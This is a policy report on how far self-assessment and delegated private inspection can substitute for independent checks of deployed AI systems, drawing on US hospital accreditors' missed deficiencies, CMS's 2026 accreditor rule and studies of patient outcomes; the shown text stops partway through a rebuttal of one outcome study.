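# Self-assessment versus independent assurance for deployed AI systems

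## Who can check an AI system, and what makes a check independent

Companies that build or run AI systems usually test those systems themselves. Governments are now deciding how far to trust these tests, how far to rely on private inspectors, and when to require a check by someone with no ties to the company. Some systems, such as a chatbot that drafts emails, can do little damage, but one that flags sick patients or screens loan applicants can hurt people who never learn that it failed. Outsiders find both kinds hard to judge because the developer or the organisation running the system holds most of the training data, test results and logs.

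*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which the leading developers largely control what gets tested, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people read the results. In 2026 California, Connecticut and Illinois passed laws that give private AI auditors or verifiers some official role. Private bodies or the makers' own employees have for decades done checks that a government inspector might otherwise do on hospitals, polluting factories, aircraft and medical devices, and there is a record of how well this works.

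### Three kinds of check

A pharmacy chain might run a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines. If a customer asks whether two drugs are safe together, a confident wrong answer would be dangerous.

The chain can have its own pharmacists check the chatbot. They write a few hundred questions, grade the answers and report to the managers who decide whether the chatbot stays online. This is self-assessment (or first-party assessment), a check of a system by the organisation that makes or runs it. It would still be self-assessment if the chain hired a consultant to write the questions. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard that defines the terms used in inspection and certification, counts an outside body's work as first-party if that body acts for the organisation and under its control.

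Delegated assurance is a check by a private body, or by the maker's own staff, that the state accepts in place of its own inspection. Suppose a law requires medicine chatbots to have a certificate, and the state licenses private firms to issue them. A pharmacy chain that makes one of these chatbots picks a licensed firm, pays its fee and sends the certificate to the regulator, which files it without running any tests. Alternatively, the regulator could authorise some of the chain's own pharmacists to sign on the state's behalf.

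Independent evaluation is a check by a body that the assessed organisation does not choose, pay, direct or silence. Real arrangements meet that description to differing degrees. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) adds that the evaluator must be able to run and repeat the tests, and that its institution must last long enough to keep testing. For example, toxicologists at a public university might use a public grant to test a company's chatbot with questions the company has never seen, and publish whatever they find. They would fail the second of these added conditions if their grant ran out before the chatbot's next update.

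The label "third-party" does not settle whether a check is independent. ISO/IEC define a third party as someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product, and they define independence as freedom from another's control or authority. Neither definition mentions money, so the certifier that the chain chose and paid can count as a third party, just as the toxicologists do. The standard classes regulators as second parties because they act for users, although a government inspector who arrives uninvited is about as independent of the pharmacy chain as a checker can be.

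"Accreditation" is similarly confusing because it has two meanings. For hospitals and schools, it means inspecting the organisation itself. In the world of standards, it means approving the bodies that do the inspecting, as the trade magazine Quality Digest explains. American health care has both levels. Private accrediting organisations inspect hospitals, and CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare (the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65), separately approves those organisations, according to its *Accrediting Organizations (AOs)*. A hospital that passes can gain "deemed status", which means that Medicare treats it as meeting its safety conditions. In this report, an accreditor is always the private body that inspects the organisation, and governments approve or license accreditors.

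### The parts of independence

A checker's independence depends on at least six things: who selects the checker, who pays, what the checker may see, what it may publish, who can dismiss it, and what follows from a bad finding. An arrangement can be strong on one of these and very weak on another, so describing a checker as simply independent or not, as people tend to do, hides these differences.

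Whoever pays for a review often chooses the reviewer too, but the two roles can be separated. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a bank to undergo a review by an outside expert. The bank always pays, but either the regulator or the bank may appoint the expert, and the reviewer's position is quite different depending on who makes the appointment. Kalkar and colleagues build on this distinction and argue that AI companies should fund their evaluators but have no say in choosing them.

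A company can also fund a check without having the power to dismiss the people who carry it out. Meta, the owner of Facebook, funds an Oversight Board that hears appeals against its decisions to remove or keep posts. The money, initially $130 million over six years, went into a trust that Meta cannot revoke. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and ending one requires the trustees' consent, so Meta cannot dismiss a member for displeasing it. However, Meta tops up the trust from time to time, so the board still depends on Meta's willingness to keep funding it.

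AI evaluators complain most often about how much they are allowed to see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that in late 2025 most outside evaluators of the most capable systems had only "black-box" access, meaning they could type in queries and read the outputs but could not see the system's internal workings. The same paper grades audits on four "AI Assurance Levels", according to how much the auditor has to take on the company's word. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) argues that auditors also need data and computing power, and that more of either may make some important audits possible even where a company resists giving access.

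An evaluator's independence may also depend on who controls the resources it needs. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African AI evaluation projects, asking who designed the tests and who controlled the computing power, funding and model access behind them. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control those resources were at most partially independent. The study covers only twelve projects, which the researchers coded from documents, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. The mechanism is still plausible, because a provider that gives an evaluator free computing credits can withdraw them.

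An evaluator may have full access to an AI system and still be unable to report what it finds. AI companies typically negotiate a separate confidential contract with each evaluator, and the contract often limits what the evaluator may say afterwards. Some secrecy is legitimate, since a full account of how testers got a model to explain a nerve agent would be dangerous. The test of independence is whether the company can also use confidentiality to suppress findings.

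The effect of a check also depends on what follows a bad finding. In ISO/IEC terms, the body that issued a certificate can suspend or withdraw it. Either step matters a great deal if the law forbids the pharmacy chain to run its chatbot uncertified, but very little if the certificate was only used for marketing. A certifier that withdraws a certificate may also lose a customer.

### How inspectors drift

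Capture happens when an inspector drifts towards serving the interests of those it inspects. Bribery can cause this, but it usually happens in more mundane ways that also affect honest inspectors.

Repeat fees are the most familiar threat to a checker's independence. A checker whose client can go elsewhere next year has a reason to please that client. Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade their securities, and a bank that failed to get the top grade from one agency tried another. Agencies gave top grades to securities built from risky mortgages, and investors relied on those grades until the housing market collapsed. A rule that payment must not depend on the result is sensible, but a checker can still lose the next contract by giving an unfavorable result.

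Other professions cap an auditor's dependence on any one client, typically at 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's annual fees. Such caps would be hard to meet in AI because only a handful of companies work at the frontier. An auditor with clients of equal size needs ten of them to keep each at 10 per cent, and seven to keep each below 15. Brundage and colleagues, who discuss these thresholds, concede that AI may need a looser one unless auditors find other work to reduce their dependence.

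An inspector that also sells advice to the companies it inspects has a second income to protect, and it may end up inspecting its own advice. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which the US Congress passed after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients. In AI, the line between inspecting and advising is still unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, lists both confirming a developer's tests and helping to design them as functions of outside assessors. An assessor that designed a company's test for biological-weapons risks is badly placed to confirm later that the test is sound.

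Shared staff are harder to legislate against. People who know how to test advanced AI have often worked for the companies that build it, hope to, or socialize with people who do. Kalkar and colleagues worry about a "monoculture" in which evaluators and developers share the same ideas about which risks matter and overlook the others. Many experts also own shares in AI companies, and a former employee of a private company may be unable to sell them at short notice. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period between jobs, but there are so few experts that a long period could leave nobody to do the audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees work on narrow technical parts of an audit without leading it.

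The last mechanism does not involve money. Where evaluation is voluntary, an evaluator works by invitation, and a developer that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator again. A charity that refuses all fees from AI companies avoids the first mechanism, but both it and a government laboratory without legal power to demand access remain fully exposed to this one.

### The case for letting companies and their delegates check

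Almost nobody proposes to abolish self-assessment. The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal ones, and *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, treats self-assessments as the usual starting point for independent work. The dispute is over whether self-assessments are enough and, if not, whether delegated assurance can provide what they lack.

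The best argument for relying on companies to check their own systems is that they know more about them. The engineers who built a system know where it is weak, and they can examine parts of it that an outsider might need months of negotiation to reach. They can also rerun their tests before each update, whereas developers change their systems so often that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Companies can also keep their own assessments private. The software industry group BSA told NTIA that forcing firms to publish their self-assessments would make them less thorough. BSA's members would benefit from that conclusion, but it is plausible, because engineers are likely to be less candid in documents they expect the public to read.

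Scarcity is the other half of the argument, and it favours delegation in particular. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues put the specialist workforce for outside safety evaluation of frontier AI at probably a few hundred full-time people worldwide. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the largest public bodies in the field, had a little over 100 technical staff. Governments struggle to recruit such people and to keep them. Private firms under public supervision could grow faster, and they would spare the state from holding all the power over AI oversight itself. Delegates also have reputations to lose. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation, because buyers want a mark they trust, and a tester that passed dangerous toasters would be wrecking the thing it sells. (Many of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that do, or might do, this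 kind of auditing, so their preference for private auditors deserves some discount.)

However, self-assessment creates a conflict of interest, because the company that decides whether a system is safe enough to release also profits from releasing it. Its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Even when no one lies, close-knit teams talk themselves out of doubts, and NTIA notes that organisations may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would. When internal results stay private, as they often do, outsiders cannot tell a careful self-assessment from a careless one.

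Delegation has many of the same problems when the company picks and pays the delegate. Concern for its reputation keeps a delegate careful only if buyers can find out that a certificate was wrong, and the buyers of those top-rated mortgage securities found out too late. A lax check by a delegate may even be worse than no check, because the regulator has stopped doing its own.

### Four questions for judging a substitute

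The two sides are mostly arguing about different things. Defenders of self-assessment talk about whether the checker can find a fault, and critics talk about whether the checker will admit to it. Accounting researchers have long kept the two apart. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, quote DeAngelo's definition from 1981, which treats the quality of an audit as the joint probability that the auditor discovers a breach and reports it:

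P(found and reported) = P(found) × P(reported, given found)

Suppose the chatbot has 100 dangerous faults. The chain's own pharmacists find 90 and tell the regulator about 40 of them. The toxicologists, working through the public chat window, find only 50 but publish them all. The toxicologists disclose more faults despite knowing much less, but that would not be true if the pharmacists had reported 60. Neither the pharmacists' superior knowledge nor their conflict of interest is enough on its own to show which group is the better check.

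Judging whether one kind of check can replace another starts with asking whether the checker finds serious faults and whether it reports them. Even an honest checker may not report what it finds, because a contract can forbid it. The checker's own reports can't show how well it finds faults, because they leave out any it missed. Somebody has to examine the same hospital, factory or model again, before it has changed much, and compare the results. For AI, this means testing the same version in the same setting, which has to happen soon because versions change often.

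A report protects people only if it leads to a repair, restriction or penalty. The consequence need not be legal. According to Brundage and colleagues, government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release, though a developer in a hurry could have released the system without fixing them.

Are outcomes better? For the pharmacy chain, this means fewer poisoned customers. Diligent checking may not improve outcomes if the checker looks at the wrong things, such as the state of the paperwork. An inspection can also work even though the inspector finds little, because a company that expects a strict inspector may fix its faults beforehand. If the effect of checking on outcomes were easy to measure, the other three questions would be redundant. It is hard to measure, partly because the organisations that seek out a strict checker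 may have been the careful ones to begin with, so this report has to rely heavily on evidence about finding, reporting and consequences.

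## US hospital accreditors and the deficiencies they missed

American hospitals offer unusually good evidence about whether delegated inspectors find faults, because for decades government inspectors checked a sample of hospitals each year soon after a private accreditor had inspected them. In fiscal 2019, the last full year before the pandemic interrupted this work, they inspected 99 hospitals and found serious deficiencies in 48. In 42 of those 48, the accreditor had missed at least one serious deficiency. Accreditors dispute what such figures prove, and some of their objections are good.

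### How a private inspection came to count for Medicare

When Congress created Medicare in 1965, it had to decide which hospitals were safe enough to be paid. Thousands needed approval within about a year, and the federal government had no inspectors for the job. The Joint Commission (then the Joint Commission on Accreditation of Hospitals), a private body founded by associations of doctors and hospitals in 1951, was already inspecting hospitals that volunteered. Congress wrote into the Medicare statute that a hospital with the Commission's accreditation would count as meeting almost all of Medicare's conditions.

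The Commission's authority came from statute, so the officials who ran Medicare could not revoke it. In 1972 Congress required the government to test the Commission's hospital inspections and report the results every year, according to CMS's *FY 2020 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2021). Officials could then show that the Commission was missing deficiencies, but they still could not revoke its authority.

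The Medicare Improvements for Patients and Providers Act of 2008 ended this arrangement. From 2010 the Commission had to apply to CMS for approval, as its competitors already did, and CMS could refuse or withdraw it. The same law extended the annual report to cover every accreditor. CMS now grants approval for up to six years, after comparing the accreditor's standards with Medicare's and reviewing its inspection methods, staff and finances.

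A hospital that wants Medicare payments can ask the state's inspection agency to examine it, or it can hire an approved accreditor. The accreditor charges a fee under contract and sends a team, in principle without warning, to read records, watch staff at work and check the building. The hospital must correct any deficiencies the team records. The accreditor then decides whether to accredit the hospital and, if it does, recommends it to CMS for deemed status. A team returns within 36 months. In the meantime, the state still investigates complaints but makes no routine inspections.

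In fiscal 2019, 3,332 hospitals had deemed status, about four-fifths of the hospitals in Medicare, excluding psychiatric and small rural hospitals. The Joint Commission dominates the accreditation market, and 88 of the 99 hospitals that state inspectors revisited that year were its clients. It has recently begun issuing guidance on AI in hospitals.

The hospital therefore chooses and pays its inspector, and can later switch to another. CMS's 2026 rule, *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest*, describes the accreditors' business model as geared towards keeping accredited facilities as clients.

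### Going back to the same hospital

The government tests accreditors through validation surveys. CMS selects facilities from the inspection schedules that accreditors send it each month. A state team then does its own full inspection within 60 days after the accreditor's inspection ends, without knowing what the accreditor found.

State inspectors grade deficiencies by severity. A "standard-level" deficiency is a less severe breach of part of a requirement. A "condition-level" deficiency substantially limits the facility's capacity to give adequate care, or harms patients' health and safety. The worst of these put patients in "immediate jeopardy", meaning the breach has caused, or is likely to cause, serious injury or death. Here, "serious" deficiencies are those at the condition level, including immediate jeopardy, and only these enter the calculation.

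CMS staff take each serious deficiency on the state's list and look for a comparable one in the accreditor's report. If even one has no match, the whole survey counts as a miss. The disparity rate is then:

disparity rate = surveys with at least one missed serious deficiency ÷ all validation surveys

The denominator includes the surveys in which the state team found nothing serious. For hospitals in fiscal 2019, the rate was 42 ÷ 99, or 42 per cent.

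The hospital bears the immediate consequence when state inspectors find a serious deficiency. CMS removes its deemed status and puts it under state supervision until it complies. If the hospital takes too long, it loses Medicare funding. Validation surveys can therefore protect patients in the hospitals that states visit, but states visited only 3 per cent of accredited hospitals in fiscal 2019.

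### From the disparity rate to the miss rate

CMS relied on the fiscal 2019 disparity rates when it issued its 2026 rule. The table below shows those rates with the underlying counts from the report to Congress. The last column is calculated from those counts. Critical access hospitals are small and mostly rural, and surgical centres operate on patients who go home the same day.

| Type of facility | Validation surveys | State found a serious deficiency | Accreditor missed at least one | Disparity rate | Missed, where the state found any |
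|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% | 75% |
| Critical access hospitals | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% | 86% |
| Surgical centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |

It is easy to read a disparity rate of 42 per cent as meaning that accreditors miss 42 per cent of serious problems. This is wrong, because an accreditor cannot miss a problem in a hospital that has none. To find out how accreditors did where there was something to find, the disparity rate has to be divided by the share of surveys in which the state found a serious deficiency. For hospitals that share was 48 ÷ 99, or 48.5 per cent:

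42.4% ÷ 48.5% = 87.5%

The accreditors of home health agencies did no better than the accreditors of hospitals at finding what state inspectors found, even though their disparity rate was 8 per cent and the hospitals' was 42 per cent. State inspectors found serious deficiencies in only eight of the 84 agencies they visited, and the accreditors had missed something in seven of those eight, or 87.5 per cent, the same proportion as for hospitals. The disparity rate was lower because serious deficiencies were rarer in home health agencies. The main reason is that their nurses visit patients at home, so there is no hospital building to keep safe from fire.

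The 88 per cent figure can mislead too, because an accreditor that caught four serious deficiencies and missed a fifth counts the same as one that missed all five. CMS also counted individual deficiencies. State inspectors cited 129 serious ones in the 48 hospitals, and accreditors had missed 72 of them, or 56 per cent. The two percentages are consistent, because the hospitals averaged 2.7 serious deficiencies each, and an inspector who misses 56 per cent of deficiencies at random would catch every one in such a hospital only about one time in nine.

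The most common problem by far was the physical environment, mostly fire safety features such as smoke barriers, sprinklers and exits. State inspectors cited 53 of these deficiencies, and accreditors had missed 24 of them (45 per cent). Accreditors missed a larger share of all other deficiencies, 48 of 76 (63 per cent), so strictness about fire safety does not by itself explain the high rates. The 48 included 11 of 17 failures of infection control and 10 of 16 violations of patients' rights.

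### How far the measure can be trusted

Accreditors object that the state team inspects later, that inspectors' judgments differ and that the samples are small. CMS concedes part of this in its report to Congress, warning that a high disparity rate "does not necessarily indicate unsatisfactory performance" and that conditions may change during the 60-day gap between inspections.

It is hard to believe that more than two-fifths of hospitals developed a new serious problem within two months of an inspection they had every reason to prepare for, although some conditions, such as whether nurses wash their hands, can change in that time. Fire safety is the best test of whether changing conditions explain the missed deficiencies, because buildings change slowly. A fire barrier that was inadequate when the state team came was very probably inadequate when the accreditor came, and accreditors still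 missed almost half of the physical problems.

The gap also makes accreditors look worse than they are. Suppose a hospital has ten serious deficiencies. The accreditor finds six, and the hospital repairs them before the state team arrives. The state team then finds only the four that the accreditor missed, so the accreditor appears to have missed 100 per cent of the deficiencies when it missed 40 per cent. This could easily happen, since a serious deficiency usually leads to a return visit after about 45 days. The 88 and 56 per cent figures therefore probably overstate how often accreditors miss deficiencies, though nobody can work out by how much from the published counts.

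The disparity rate itself does not have this problem, because a hospital that has repaired everything no longer counts against its accreditor. It measures how often a recently inspected hospital has a serious deficiency that the accreditor did not record. This may be the more useful number for a regulator that has given up its own routine inspections. On that reading, Medicare was relying on incomplete inspections in about two out of five hospitals.

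The objection about judgment is harder to answer, because two honest inspectors can disagree about whether a lapse is serious or minor. In one passage of CMS's report, staff look for a match among all the deficiencies that the accreditor recorded, but in another they look only among the serious ones. Under the second description, an accreditor that noticed a blocked exit but graded it as minor would count as having missed it.

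The method also lacks a control, because nobody sends a second state team to the same hospital to see how much of the first team's list it would miss. If state teams would miss 30 per cent of each other's findings, a rate of 56 per cent for accreditors would look much less damning. Accreditors also get no credit for finding real problems that the state overlooked. The disparity rate measures disagreement with the state, which reflects accreditors' errors only to the extent that the state is right.

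Small samples matter less for the national hospital figure than for comparisons between accreditors. With 99 surveys, the margin of error puts the national figure between roughly 33 and 52 per cent. The disparity rate was also stable, at 45 per cent in fiscal 2017 and 47 per cent in 2018. Over the three years, state inspectors found serious deficiencies in 152 of 301 hospitals, and at 135 of those hospitals accreditors had missed at least one.

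DNV, one of the Joint Commission's competitors, advertised that it had by far the lowest hospital disparity rate in fiscal 2018, at 26 per cent from 19 surveys. A year later its rate was 43 per cent, slightly above the Joint Commission's 42 per cent, but this came from three misses in seven surveys. There were too few surveys in either year to show much about DNV, so a hospital or patient could not have used these rates to pick the stricter accreditor.

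Even with generous allowances for all this, the record is poor, and CMS has long known this. Its report says disparity rates have been above an acceptable level for most facility types since fiscal 2000 and describes their recent course as "virtual stagnation". Before the 2021 report, CMS's remedies were mostly mild: training, feedback and, from 2017, monthly calls with each accreditor. In that report, CMS said it would also require action plans.

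### Watching the inspectors at work

In 2018 CMS began a pilot in which state inspectors accompanied accreditors on their inspections instead of inspecting the hospitals again. The state inspectors filled in a worksheet and scored the accreditors' surveyors on skill, knowledge and performance. CMS carried out 24 of these joint inspections in fiscal 2019 and had completed 30 by December 2021. It paused the pilot in August 2019 to study the lessons and planned to restart it in fiscal 2022. CMS's account to Congress contains no scores, so it does not show whether accreditors did better or worse under observation than the disparity rates suggest.

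Joint inspections solve the timing problem, because both teams see the same hospital on the same day, and they spare the hospital a second visit. But they lose the most valuable feature of the old method, which was that the accreditor did not know which of its inspections the state would check. If surveyors miss things because they are badly trained, observation should reveal it, but accreditors that go easy on paying clients are unlikely to do so in front of a state official.

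The pandemic reduced the number of validation surveys in fiscal 2020, and CMS says it has kept look-back surveys, the old method, suspended since then. CMS has continued to publish annual reports, including the *FY 2021 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2023). *A summary of the CMS report to congress* (2025), from MLO, a trade magazine for medical laboratories, covers the edition for fiscal 2022, which the pandemic also affected. But CMS still relied on disparity rates from fiscal 2019 when it justified its new rule in June 2026, and the United States has gone more than six years without a comparable measure of how much its hospital accreditors miss.

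### Fees, consulting and divided loyalties

In September 2017 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation of the Joint Commission, "Watchdog Awards Hospitals Seal of Approval Even After Problems Emerge". The newspaper reported that the Commission seldom withdrew accreditation from hospitals where state inspectors had found serious violations. It also pointed to a possible conflict between accreditors' inspections and the consulting services they sell. CMS opened an investigation in response. In March 2018 the House Energy and Commerce Committee began its own inquiry and wrote to CMS and the four organisations that accredited hospitals.

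Four of the nine accreditors that the new rule covers sell consulting. A hospital can pay its accreditor for a mock inspection and a written report of what the real team would probably find, and some accreditors advertise how closely they can simulate a real inspection. The same accreditor then sends a team to decide whether the hospital passes. CMS worries that an accreditor might overlook deficiencies at a client's hospital to show that its advice worked. It also mentions that an accreditor might exaggerate deficiencies at hospitals that have not bought advice, to persuade them to buy some.

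CMS asked for opinions on accreditors' consulting in December 2018 and received 128 comments, which split about evenly. Accreditors and the facilities that used their consulting mostly saw no conflict of interest, while patient advocates, provider associations and one accreditor saw one. The defenders argued, reasonably, that the people who write the standards are well placed to explain them, and that a hospital that learns about a fault from a consultant can fix it sooner. They also pointed to "firewalls", internal barriers that stop consultants and inspectors from sharing information. One accreditor said that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had reviewed its firewall and found no concerns.

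CMS answered that a firewall is not enough, because bias might enter through the accreditation decision rather than the inspection. This argument is persuasive. A surveyor who doesn't know which hospitals buy advice may write an honest report, but the executives who decide how to act on it still run an organisation that earns money from both accreditation and advice.

Surveyors and board members can also have conflicts of interest. Accreditors often hire surveyors who also work in hospitals, because they know how hospitals run. CMS says it recently came across two cases in which a surveyor was also employed by a facility that the accreditor was accrediting. In one of them, the surveyor had an administrative job at a rehabilitation facility under inspection, and the accreditor had not told CMS. No specific federal regulation forbade such dual employment outside home health and hospice care.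 CMS also notes that most accreditors' board members have interests in or relationships with facilities that the accreditor inspects, and that many are senior managers there, such as chief executives.

Accreditors also gave hospitals more warning than state inspectors did. Some phoned up to an hour ahead, some let hospitals name "blackout dates" when they did not want to be inspected, and others inspected in the same month of every cycle. Hospitals defended the phone calls as a security measure, because impostors had used fake credentials to get in. CMS replied that facilities under state inspection had reported no such incidents, and that an hour is enough to call in extra staff.

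This evidence shows that accreditors had reasons and opportunities to be lenient, but not that they were. CMS says it has seen no evidence that larger facilities that buy consulting consistently do better on inspections than smaller ones that do not. The disparity rates cannot settle the question either, because a deficiency the surveyor never noticed looks the same in the data as one the surveyor noticed but left out. In DeAngelo's terms, the rates reflect the product of finding and reporting, and nobody has measured the two separately.

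Slight evidence suggests that ignorance explains part of the problem. Accreditors had particular trouble with a new edition of the fire code, which CMS began to enforce in late 2016. CMS gave them access to training on it, and by fiscal 2019 they were doing better on the physical environment relative to other conditions, except at critical access hospitals. Nothing about their fees had changed in the meantime, and training should have made little difference if they had been overlooking fire-safety problems as favours to clients.

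### What the 2026 rule adopted

CMS proposed new rules for accreditors in February 2024 and published the final version on 16 June 2026. It kept the restrictions on consulting but cut back the reporting that would have let it watch for violations as they happened.

| Subject | Proposed in 2024 | Adopted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting for facilities that the accreditor inspects | Banned before the first inspection, in the 12 months before each later one, and in response to a complaint that the accreditor received | Same bans, with a narrower definition of consulting |
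| Reports to CMS about consulting clients | Twice a year | On request, and when the accreditor applies for approval |
| Surveyors' declarations of their interests | Sent to CMS every year | Kept by the accreditor, and shown to CMS on request and when it applies for approval |
| Advance notice of inspections | Banned | Adopted unchanged |
| Penalties for banned consulting | Review of the accreditor's programme, or loss of its approval | Adopted unchanged |

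CMS made a real concession to accreditors on the definition of consulting. Under the 2024 text, consulting included almost any education that an accreditor sold, perhaps even a ticket to its annual conference. After accreditors protested, CMS wrote a narrower definition, based on one a commenter had suggested. It covers mock inspections, help with plans to correct deficiencies and help preparing for a particular inspection. Accreditors may still sell general education.

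The restrictions still allow a lot of consulting. In a 36-month cycle, an accreditor may sell consulting to a hospital for the first 24 months and must stop for the last 12. CMS argues that early advice leads to lasting repairs, whereas advice just before an inspection leads to quick fixes. That may well be true, but the hospital is still a client whose consulting business the accreditor will want to keep in the next cycle. The limits also apply to each hospital separately. An accreditor that inspects one hospital in a chain may sell consulting to a sister hospital at any time, as long as it does not accredit that hospital too.

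The rule also creates a problem for firewalls between an accreditor's consulting and accreditation arms. To obey the 12-month ban, the consulting arm has to know which hospitals the organisation accredits and when their next inspections are due. A commenter pointed this out, and CMS agreed.

The final rule also bars accreditors' owners, surveyors and employees, and their immediate families, from taking part in inspections of facilities where they have a financial interest or other relationship, according to *CMS Tightens Oversight of Healthcare Accreditors in Final Rule*, an article from the Pennsylvania local news site MyChesCo. The article also reports that CMS is making direct observation of accreditors, as in the pilot, a formal method of validation. MLO's *CMS Administrator Dr. Mehmet Oz* (2026) adds that accreditors' surveyors must take CMS's training and that accreditors must report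 more of their findings.

The 2024 proposal included a question about whether it is a conflict of interest for hospital executives to sit on accreditors' boards, but it did not include a ban. The rule also does not change who chooses and pays the accreditor. It takes effect on 16 June 2027 (GAO, 2026), and until then accreditors can still sell hospitals mock inspections in the months before the real one.

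## Whether accredited hospitals have better patient outcomes

A deficiency that an accreditor misses may never hurt anyone. A hospital can have a faulty smoke barrier for decades without a fire, and a hospital that passes every inspection can still employ a careless surgeon. Researchers have therefore studied patient outcomes as well as inspection reports, including how many patients die within a month and how many are readmitted.

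American patients fare about the same whether a private accreditor or the state inspects their hospital. This is weak evidence about whether inspection works, because nearly every hospital seeks Medicare payments and must accept one inspector or the other to get them. Better evidence comes from the weeks when inspectors are on site and from a randomised trial in jails.

### Comparing 4,400 hospitals

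Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018), in *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected. They used Medicare records of 4.2 million admissions in 2014, covering 15 common medical conditions, such as pneumonia, and six kinds of surgery, such as hip replacement. They counted deaths within 30 days of admission and unplanned readmissions within 30 days of discharge. State-inspected hospitals made up about a quarter of the sample but had only 4 per cent of the admissions, because most are small.

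Raw death rates would be misleading, since a hospital with older and sicker patients will have more deaths however good its care is. Lam and colleagues dealt with this by regression, a method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result. In simplified form, their model was:

hospital's death rate = baseline + patients' characteristics + hospital's characteristics + region + accreditation + chance

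The patients' characteristics were age, sex, other illnesses recorded in the billing data, and whether they qualified for Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes. The hospital's characteristics included its size, ownership, teaching status and rural or urban location. The region term meant that hospitals were in effect compared with others in the same part of the country. The accreditation term is the difference that remains after the model adjusts for the other variables.

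The researchers made four main comparisons (deaths and readmissions, each for medical and surgical patients). Making several comparisons raises the probability that at least one will show a difference by chance, so they divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by four and required a P value below 0.0125. For patients' ratings of their care, they required a P value below 0.01.

| Outcome, after adjustment | Accredited | State-inspected | P value | Significant? |
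|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% | 0.03 | No |
| Deaths, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.99 | No |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% | below 0.001 | Yes, accredited better |
| Readmissions, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% | 0.75 | No |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 | below 0.001 | Yes, state-inspected better |

Patients rated accredited hospitals lower on communication with doctors and nurses, on how quickly staff responded, and on quietness and cleanliness. Only about three in ten patients returned the survey, so these ratings deserve less weight than the counts of deaths and readmissions.

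Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation "is not associated with lower mortality", but their numbers for medical patients don't justify so strong a claim. The mortality gap was 0.4 percentage points, or one death for every 250 patients. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.1 to 0.8 points, so the gap would have been significant under the ordinary threshold. The study used a stricter threshold, which reduces false positives but makes a real difference easier to miss. However, when the researchers repeated the analysis with data from 2015, they described the two groups' death and readmission rates as similar, which is a reason not to make much of the gap.

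### The objections from accreditors and surgeons

The Joint Commission sent the journal a formal rebuttal by two of its executives, David Baker and Mark Chassin. Porter summarises their case in *Biased Against Accredited Hospitals?*. Pellegrini (2019) made many of the same points in a personal column in the Bulletin of the American College of Surgeons. The column carried a disclaimer that it might not reflect the College's views.

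Their main complaint was that the two groups of hospitals were too different to compare. Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93 per cent had fewer than 100 beds, while almost two-thirds of the accredited ones were larger than that. All 234 major teaching hospitals were in the accredited group.

Lam and colleagues adjusted for size and teaching status, but adjustment only works well where the groups overlap. If no major teaching hospital is state-inspected, the result depends on the assumption that accreditation makes the same difference there as elsewhere. There were still plenty of small hospitals for a fair comparison, since 1,216 accredited hospitals and 987 state-inspected ones had fewer than 100 beds. Pellegrini therefore goes too far in arguing that the mismatch rules out any valid result. Lam and colleagues could have answered much of the criticism by reporting the small-hospital comparison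 separately, but their extra analyses varied the years, not hospital size.

The critics are on firmer ground about how ill the patients were. Billing data show that a patient had pneumonia and diabetes, but not whether the patient walked in or arrived unconscious. Large hospitals tend to get the more severe cases, which would make accredited hospitals look worse than they are. (Lam and colleagues reply that Medicare uses the same data to rank and pay hospitals, but this only shows that the data are customary.)

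Other biases work in the opposite direction and make accreditation look more effective than it is. Hospitals choose whether to seek accreditation, and those with more money are more likely both to seek it and to have good outcomes anyway. Fees seem to deter some hospitals. *Association between hospital accrediting agencies and hospital outcomes of care* (Kato and Zikos, 2022) cites an older study in which high fees made rural hospitals less likely to seek the Joint Commission's accreditation. Large hospitals may also record their patients' secondary illnesses more thoroughly, which would make those patients look sicker on paper and lower the hospitals' adjusted death rates. It isn't clear which set of biases is larger.

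The critics are right about surgery. Small hospitals rarely perform four of the six procedures, including coronary bypass and the removal of part of a lung. According to Baker and Chassin, more than 80 per cent of the surgical cases in the state-inspected group were hip replacements, and fewer than one in a hundred of those patients die. The model adjusted for differences between procedures, but it could not make up for having so few cases of the others. The identical 2.4 per cent death rates are therefore very weak evidence about major surgery.

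Baker and Chassin also argued that the study, read properly, shows accreditation saving lives. They multiplied the gap of 0.4 points by the roughly 3 million medical admissions at the Joint Commission's hospitals:

3,000,000 × 0.004 = 12,000 fewer deaths

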